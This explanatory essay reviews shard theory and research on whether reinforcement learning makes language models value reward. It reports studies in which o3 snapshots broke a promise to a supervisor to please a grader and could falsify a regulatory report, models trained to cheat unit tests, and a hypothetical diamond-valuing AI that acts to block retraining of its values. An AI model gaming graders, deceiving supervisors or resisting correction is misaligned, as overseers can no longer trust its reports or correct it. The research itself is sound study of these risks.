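A model that tries to please its grader and a model that tries to do what its developers intend behave identically as long as the grader rewards the intended behavior. In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) distinguish the two by giving the model false beliefs that the grader rewards the opposite of what the developers intend, then checking which of the two it follows.

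They give the model these beliefs by training it on thousands of invented memos, news articles and papers that describe what each party prefers. None of these documents shows an AI system acting on the preferences, so the model has no behavior to copy. They don't put the beliefs in the prompt because a capable model may recognize a test there and change its behavior.

In an early version, the documents described only one party's preference, and this failed. A model built to please OpenAI's leadership read that EU law required a certain coding style, inferred that the leadership would want to obey the law, and adopted the style. The researchers therefore trained two copies of each model with the preferences swapped. In one copy the grader $G$ prefers a feature $f$, such as double quotes, while the developer $D$ prefers the alternative, $\neg f$. If $R$ is how often a copy's output has the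 feature, the measure is

$$\Delta_f = \text{logit}\, R(G_f, D_{\neg f}) - \text{logit}\, R(G_{\neg f}, D_f)$$

where $\text{logit}\, R = \ln\frac{R}{1-R}$. A positive value means the model sides with the grader. Højmark and colleagues checked the method on models they had trained to please a known party, and it mostly identified the right one. The exception was a model trained to please users, which on three of four evaluations appeared to lean slightly toward the grader.

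They then applied it to snapshots from a reinforcement learning run of OpenAI's o3 that included no safety training. In one test, the model must promise a supervisor not to use a file-editing tool, but it can't finish its coding task without that tool. The late snapshot broke its promise 87% of the time when the documents described a grader that rewards finishing the task and a leadership that wants honesty. It did so 9% of the time when the grader rewarded honesty and the leadership wanted the task finished. An early snapshot broke its promise 40% and 24% of the time. On the log-odds scale above, the gap grew from about 0.7 in the early snapshot to 4.2 in the late one. A second test, in which the model could falsify a regulatory report, showed the same pattern.

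The late snapshot's rate was already close to 87% before it read any of the documents, so the documents didn't teach it to lie for the grader. The large change came from the belief that the grader rewards honesty, which made a model that usually broke its promises mostly honest.

Coding style gave similar results. Averaged over 14 evaluations, the pull toward the grader increased during the run, whether the grader conflicted with users, the leadership or EU law. Results for conflicts that didn't involve the grader changed much less. The trend was clear on short Python problems and on the promise task, and mixed on two of the other main evaluations.

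This result does not meet Turner's criteria, because the model lied to a supervisor but did not try to alter its reward or deceive the grader. The 87% condition also does not suit his purposes, because finishing the task also pleased the grader. The reverse condition comes closer to meeting the criteria, since the late snapshot usually left the task undone when it believed the grader wanted honesty. But the early snapshot also did that 76% of the time, and the researchers suspect the documents made honesty more salient in general.

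Other tests in the same study came closer to Turner's choice. In one hand-picked example, a user asks for an odd number, but the model can see that the grader rewards even ones and decides to satisfy it. Across the tests designed to bring out such behavior, the two snapshots aimed their final action at the grader in 39–42% of cases, well below 70%.

The study still counts against the forecast in its original form. *Reward is not the optimization target* defines a reward optimizer by what it chooses, and that definition doesn't require tampering. Turner's 2025 criteria are stricter, so a model could meet the 2022 definition without contradicting the published forecast. Højmark and colleagues measured reward-seeking, the degree to which behavior depends on beliefs about the grader. They can't tell whether the model values the grader's approval for its own sake or as a means to something else.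 Turner claimed that agents won't come to value reward "intrinsically and primarily", which he can still defend, though less easily than in 2025.

All of the o3 evidence comes from a single training run, though the same method also showed more reward-seeking in two other models after training by Redwood Research, an AI safety group, had taught them to cheat on unit tests. On one style feature, the average pull toward the grader rose from 33 to 86 percentage points in OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b, but only from 2 to 15 in Kimi K2.5. In *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?*, vigji (2026) tried to replicate the o3 result on Olmo 3, an open model with published snapshots from before and after reinforcement learning, and found no such effect. The effect may depend on how a developer trains the model, or the documents may not have instilled the beliefs in Olmo 3. Højmark and colleagues needed many attempts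 to get their documents working, and they warn that a null result on a new model is hard to interpret.

### Why varied training may favor reward-seeking

If reward-seeking does grow during training, the breadth of modern training is a plausible cause. *Trait hitchhiking*, as one research team calls it, is the simplest version of the mechanism: a trait can spread because it accompanies success, even if nobody rewards the trait itself. *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training* (2026) describes this with the Price equation from evolutionary biology. For a trait $s$ that each output either has or lacks, one update changes the trait's average frequency by

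$$\Delta T = \text{Cov}(w, s)$$

where $w$ is the factor by which the update multiplies an output's probability. In a small simulated policy, traits that went along with reward became more common and traits that went against it became rarer, as the equation predicts. This is Turner's point about red objects in mathematical form. But redness accompanies reward only in some environments, while working out what the grader wants can help in nearly all of them.

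*Physics of RL* (2026) turns that difference into a toy model. Let $p$ be the probability that the system reasons about reward on a given attempt, $s_R$ its success rate when it does, and $s_L$ its success rate when it relies on local skills instead. Its overall success rate is

$$p\, s_R + (1-p)\, s_L$$

and training pushes $p$ up whenever $s_R$ exceeds $s_L$. Both approaches can eventually reach perfect scores, at which point the pressure disappears. Each also improves faster the more the system uses it. The outcome therefore depends on which one gets ahead first.

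With a single environment, a local skill that is common at the start can improve quickly enough to beat reward-seeking. With a hundred environments, a trick for sorting lists helps in one, but practice at guessing what a grader checks may carry over to the other ninety-nine. In the model, adding environments can make reward-seeking win even if it starts out very rare. The number of environments needed follows roughly a power law, so each tenfold drop in the starting probability of reward-seeking multiplies the number needed by about the same factor.

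This result depends on reward-seeking having an advantage on average at the start, and on its transferring between environments at least as well as local skills do. The model also unrealistically assumes that an agent that reasons about reward gains nothing from getting better at the task itself. Relaxing that assumption would make reward-seeking win more easily. In the discussion of *Physics of RL*, one reader pointed out that arithmetic also generalizes well and has nothing to do with seeking reward. So training across many environments favors general strategies, and reward-seeking is only one of them. Turner had noticed the basic effect in 2022. He wrote that a curriculum of mazes and sonnets might reinforce thoughts about reward from many directions at once, but that it would select just as strongly for agents that simply do the rewarded activities.

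*Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), by Teun van der Weij and colleagues at Apollo Research, OpenAI, Anthropic and Redwood Research, offers a more general framework called Trait Selection Decomposition. It breaks the change in a trait's frequency into the separate training pressures behind it, so that researchers can measure them. Arguments about why traits spread are still mostly qualitative, and the researchers think measurements would provide a common basis for comparing and testing them. A developer who knew which pressure was spreading a misaligned trait could also address the cause.

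The researchers tested the decomposition on several models and training setups, but a direct test of the claim about reward-seeking would be more like the experiment *Physics of RL* proposes. That experiment would involve giving a language model a small initial tendency to reason about reward, training copies of it on single environments and on mixtures, and checking whether a weaker initial tendency is enough for that reasoning to become dominant in the mixtures.

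## How well does the theory explain human values and predict trained agents?

Shard theory is meant to cover all the values a learner might acquire, of which reward-seeking is only one. In *Shard Theory: An Overview*, Udell describes its aim as explaining how reinforcement schedules relate to the values that people and AI systems learn. If it succeeds, we should be able to use past reinforcement events to explain why a person cares about some things more than others, or to predict what an agent will want after a given course of training.

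### A drowning child and an obedient volunteer

Most people would ruin an expensive pair of shoes to save a child drowning in front of them, but few would give the same amount of money to save a child far away. Pope and Turner try to explain this contrast, made famous by the philosopher Peter Singer, in their September essay. They suppose that a hardwired circuit gives reward when a person sees a smile. Over the years, an adult cheers up unhappy children or helps a lost one find their parents, and the reward from the smiles that follow strengthens the thoughts that led to those actions. Because nearly all of this happens face to face, the resulting shard activates most strongly when the adult can see a child, less strongly when the adult only knows about the child, and least at the thought that people are suffering somewhere.

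They explain Stanley Milgram's obedience experiments in a similar way. An experimenter told volunteers to give a stranger increasingly strong electric shocks, which were fake. In the best-known version, 26 of 40 volunteers went all the way to 450 volts. In their view, parents and teachers have rewarded almost everyone for obeying, so an authority figure and an official-looking procedure activate shards that have much less influence in everyday life. This fits Milgram's variations, in which obedience fell from 65% to 40% when the victim was in the same room, and to about 20% when the experimenter gave orders by telephone.

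Pope and Turner call such explanations retrodictions, and they don't claim they could have calculated the 65% beforehand. Other theories fit the same facts. For example, people might care more about nearby children because humans evolved in small groups, where distant strangers hardly mattered. To tell the two explanations apart, researchers would need to study people with unusual histories, such as aid workers who have spent years being thanked over video by children on another continent. If shard theory is right, distance should matter less to them.

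To show that the theory can't explain just anything, Pope and Turner apply it to a made-up claim that people become timid, and easier to sell things to, around tall sunflowers. The only relevant reinforcement events they can think of are pleasant ones, which would make people want to look at sunflowers. The theory therefore correctly predicts that people have no shard that makes them timid around sunflowers.

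This rules out only something that nobody believed. If the effect were real, a determined theorist could probably explain it with some reinforcement history, perhaps that small children lose sight of their parents among tall plants. When a reader asked for falsifiable predictions, the authors replied that the theory is easiest to refute through its assumptions, for example by showing that the brain doesn't do reinforcement learning. Direct experiments on adults are hard because their shards should depend sensitively on past events that nobody has recorded.

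### Gaps the authors admit

Shard theory doesn't explain why an embarrassing text message triggers a penalty or, more generally, how learned reinforcers such as praise and good grades act as rewards when no gene refers to them. Shard theorists disagree about whether the reward circuits can use the learned world model. If they can, embarrassment is easier to explain, but genes then have more ways to shape values than the story of the baby and the juice suggests.

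The theory also has trouble explaining moral reflection. Someone can read an argument alone, decide that eating meat is wrong and never eat it again, without any external reward. Resolving a contradiction may itself be rewarding, but if every change of mind counts as evidence of a hidden reward, the theory predicts little. Cultural learning is also hard to explain, since children often pick up values by watching and listening, before they have done anything that someone could reward.

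Pope and Turner also suspect that many biases are learned. One may be the sunk-cost bias, the tendency to continue with something because of what one has already put into it. Pigeons seemed to show this bias in an experiment, which appears to count against their view. Pigeons also learn from reward, so the result doesn't rule out that the bias is learned, but they can't have learned it from being told not to waste things.

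Udell's puzzle is that credit assignment improves with age. A rule that credits the last 30 seconds might work for a baby, but an adult can trace a promotion back to a course taken two years earlier. If learned values take part in that reasoning, a person's existing shards help decide which shards the next reward strengthens, and a theory of value formation would need to explain how.

### If values are heritable

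Geoffrey Miller, an evolutionary psychologist, argued in October 2022 that shard theory is close to a "blank slate" view of human nature and that genetic evidence contradicts it. He cited a 2015 meta-analysis of twin studies in which the average heritability of 17,804 traits was 49%. Heritability is the share of the differences between people in a population that is associated with differences in their genes. For political values, it is about 40%. Miller reasoned that if genes only set up a few crude rewards and experience does the rest, heritability should fall as people grow up, but for many traits it rises. For intelligence, it rises from about 20% in infancy to about 80% in adulthood.

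Pope was surprised by the "blank slate" label, since his rough guess was that genes explain about half the variation in a typical trait, including values. He said the theory is about how genes influence values and predicts no particular level of heritability, though it probably rules out extreme genetic determinism. Turner pointed to mathematical ability, which is heritable although evolution is unlikely to have built it in directly. Genes might instead affect how well certain brain regions learn.

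Steven Byrnes, whose account of the brain strongly influenced shard theory, explained the rise with age by proposing that people born with different reward functions gradually find different friends, books and ways of living. A child with an innate leaning toward authoritarian politics has to come across the arguments before they can appeal to her.

These replies seem to answer the objection about heritability, because a gene that makes some experience more rewarding will change thousands of later reinforcement events. Miller's other finding, that growing up in the same home has surprisingly little effect on many traits, is harder to explain. Parents supply many of a child's rewards and penalties, so one would expect them to affect their children's values more. Perhaps a child's own sensitivities matter more than anything the parents do, but shard theory gave no reason to expect that.

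Miller also rejected the argument that genes can't attach a fear to a learned concept such as death. He said a developmental recipe that works is enough, and evolution doesn't have to locate the finished concept any more than it has to inspect a finished heart. Turner agreed that evolution has made people afraid in deadly situations. He doubted only that genes can specify a circuit that fires if and only if someone is thinking about death, and on that narrower claim he and Miller nearly agreed.

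### Conscious plans and brain structure

*Shard Theory: is it true for humans?* (2024), a review of the relevant psychology and neuroscience, finds that the theory describes conditioning well but leaves out much of the rest of human learning. People can deliberately direct their attention and override conditioned urges, and most of the ideas behind their long-term plans probably come from other people. This criticism is partly unfair because shard theory does include planning, but the theory explains little about how the planner works. The review also describes an experiment that fits shard theory fairly well, in which colored circles that had earned participants money kept capturing their attention, more so in people who released more dopamine.

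In the discussion, a commenter with a 23-year career in computational neuroscience agreed with the review. He thought shard theory was right about how reinforcement learning networks learn but wrong about people, who also choose explicit goals. He expected advanced AI to do the same.

Another commenter, Martin, defended the claim that values depend relatively little on brain structure. The review had argued that a dog given a person's experiences would still have different values. Martin replied that a dog's brain would produce different rewards and abilities, and therefore different reinforcement events. Once those are held constant, he thought, structure should matter little, so people who are deaf from a brain defect should have values like those of people who are deaf from an ear defect. This prediction is more useful than the sunflower example because someone could check it. The review's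 author thought the remaining disagreement was one of degree.

### Nine theses

*Disentangling Shard Theory into Atomic Claims* suggests that shard theory is a set of related claims that should be evaluated separately, so it is a mistake to ask whether the theory as a whole is true. Lawrence Chan, an alignment researcher, had already divided the theory into nine theses in December 2022.

| Thesis | Chan's verdict |
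|---|---|
| Agents are made of shards | Doubtful; there is no precise definition and no procedure for finding one |
| Shards care about concepts in the agent's world model | Agrees that smart agents have world models |
| Shards bid for plans in ways shaped by reinforcement | Agrees that reinforcement shapes what is inside an agent |
| The reward function is a poor guide to what an agent pursues | Partly agrees, but expects broad training to favor pursuing reward |
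| Goal-directed shards take over | Agrees that agents become more coherent; unsure how |
| Values depend heavily on the order of experience and little on architecture | Accepts some dependence on order; confused about architecture |
| Developers can reliably shape values through the reward schedule | Possible in principle, hard in practice |
| Goal misgeneralization is not a separate problem for alignment | Sympathetic, but finds the usual division of the problem useful |
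| The theory describes human values well | Leaves this to experts; it doesn't match his own inner experience |

Some of his doubts rest on small networks trained to do clock arithmetic. One type of network solved the task using three to five key frequencies, while another used up to 50. Even networks of the same type, trained on the same data, learned different frequencies when they started from different random weights. These frequencies are not values, but the example shows that training data alone does not always determine what a network learns.

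Turner's reply mainly disputed the argument that selecting agents for high reward produces agents that care about reward. He said that a wolf with a sniper rifle would be extremely fit, but wolves don't evolve rifles because no series of mutations would produce them. In his view, predicting what selection will produce requires knowing the mechanism. He put the chance that agents end up making decisions mainly based on something very close to reward at roughly 2–5%, and the chance that they care about reward at least somewhat for its own sake at about 60%.

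### Training an AI to value diamonds

In October 2022 Turner described how developers might use the theory to build an AI system that values diamonds when it is simple and still values them when it is extremely capable. Diamonds avoid the complications of human values. He would have counted the plan a success even if the AI killed everyone, as long as it then made a lot of diamonds.

The system first learns about the world through prediction and by imitating people, some of whom are fetching diamonds. Developers then reward it for approaching a diamond and penalize it for approaching other objects put in the diamond's place. They then give it harder tasks, such as chess and mazes, each with a diamond at the end. Success at a task strengthens the computations specific to that task, but every success also strengthens the diamond shard. Eventually the system understands its own training well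 enough to foresee that more training could weaken its interest in diamonds, and it acts to prevent that.

Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute replied in *Contra shard theory in the context of the diamond maximizer* (2022). He argued that training centered on diamonds wouldn't produce much intelligence, and that tasks that did would also reward goals such as understanding the world. The system might learn to value glitter, or being near diamonds, instead of the existence of diamonds. And when it began to reflect on its conflicting values, the strongest one might not win. For example, a person may loudly enjoy mocking a rival group but feel faintly uneasy about it, and on reflection the unease may win.

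Turner answered that chess and mazes do require thought, and that he expected other shards to form alongside the diamond shard. He argued that a system that mostly decides by counting diamonds would reject any change to its values that led to fewer diamonds. He agreed that being loud isn't enough for a shard to survive reflection, and that it also has to be active during reflection. He also agreed that the diamond shard might not form properly, and said this was one of the main ways he expected the story to go wrong.

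On reflection, one commenter noted that an urge to eat ice cream whenever one sees it is very different from a belief that eating ice cream is valuable in itself. Shards tied to planning, such as a drive for power or knowledge, would be better placed to influence the system when it started to reflect, and it might then treat the diamond shard as an urge to work around. Turner's plan puts diamonds at the end of every task, but that doesn't guarantee that the system will think in terms of diamonds when it reflects.

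### Inside a maze-solving network

The best-known attempt to find shards in an artificial network is "Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network" (2023), by Turner, Ulisse Mini, Peli Grietzer and colleagues. Other researchers had trained the network to steer a mouse to a piece of cheese, which was always in the top-right part of the maze during training.

Turner's team wrote down predictions as they worked, and invited readers to do the same before seeing the results. One question was whether the team could edit the network so that the mouse reached the cheese at most half as often, without much reducing how often it reached the top-right corner. Another was whether they would conclude that the network had a single objective, several goals active in different contexts, or something stranger.

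The trained network pursued several goals. When the cheese was not in the corner, the mouse sometimes went to the cheese and sometimes to the corner. It was more likely to go to the cheese when the straight-line distance was short, even if walls blocked the way, although the network received the whole maze as input. About halfway through the network, the researchers found eleven channels that tracked the cheese's position. By changing a single number there, out of tens of thousands, they could often draw the mouse toward a location they chose, most reliably in the upper right. They also recorded how the network's internal activity differed with and without cheese. When they subtracted that difference as the mouse moved, it mostly ignored the cheese and headed for the corner.

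The network's two goals compete depending on context, and one can be largely removed while the other keeps working, so they look a lot like shards. But this was one small network, which the team had picked because it looked interesting, and they identified circuits for the cheese but not for the corner. They also didn't test the link to reinforcement events. Cheese and corner had both accompanied reward throughout training, so either goal is unsurprising, but that history isn't enough to predict how strong each should be.

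### Predicting goals from a training history

Brown and Young (2026), in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, tested that link much more directly. They trained agents to reach an object of a particular color and shape in a maze, such as a red cross, then trained some of them in a second stage with a different object. This gave 108 agents with known training histories. They tested each agent in mazes containing two objects, covering every pair from a set of 24, and recorded which object it reached first.

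Nothing in training required these choices to be consistent, but they mostly were. Brown and Young gave each object a score for each agent, and modeled the probability of choosing $A$ over $B$ as

$$P(A \text{ over } B) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(s_A - s_B)}}$$

If a cross scores 2, a ring 1 and a plus sign 0, the agent should choose the cross over the ring 73% of the time and over the plus sign 88% of the time. Scores fitted to some of the pairs correctly predicted the favorite in 90% of the other pairs. These preferences are more consistent than one might expect from a set of context-dependent shards, although the mazes varied little in context.

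The agents' histories affected their values as shard theory would suggest. Values from the first stage survived the second, even when the two goals had nothing in common. If the goals shared a feature, agents came to value that feature more, and the new goal's other feature less, than they otherwise would have. In that case, reversing the order of the stages could change the final values considerably. This supports a step in Turner's diamond plan, where a diamond appears in every reward event and crowds out alternatives.

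But under the same reward rule, agents generally cared more about shape than color, and crosses influenced them most and black least. Brown and Young connect the preference for shape with known biases of this type of network. So architecture matters, and agents can come to value a feature that developers never meant to emphasize, which was Soares's worry about glitter.

Brown and Young then tried to predict an agent's choices from its training history. Their method, latent policy gradients, replaces the network with a few numbers for what the agent values and simulates how reward would change them. It predicted the choices well, including for kinds of training history it had not been fitted to. This is the closest anyone has come to the map from reinforcement schedules to values that Udell described, though it covers only colored shapes in small mazes. The method also has to account for how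 noticeable each feature is to the network. The Alice and Bob experiment similarly showed that what reward selects depends on what the model has already learned.

Work on shard theory itself never produced such a model. One critic objected that shard theory was neither a theory nor a hypothesis, and that it left out the most interesting question, how a rational agent emerges from a collection of shards. Turner replied that he had burned out before getting past the introductory material, and that more theory had seemed less important when he hadn't yet confirmed some basic suspicions about real systems. He has since said that he is less committed to reasoning about which shards will form.
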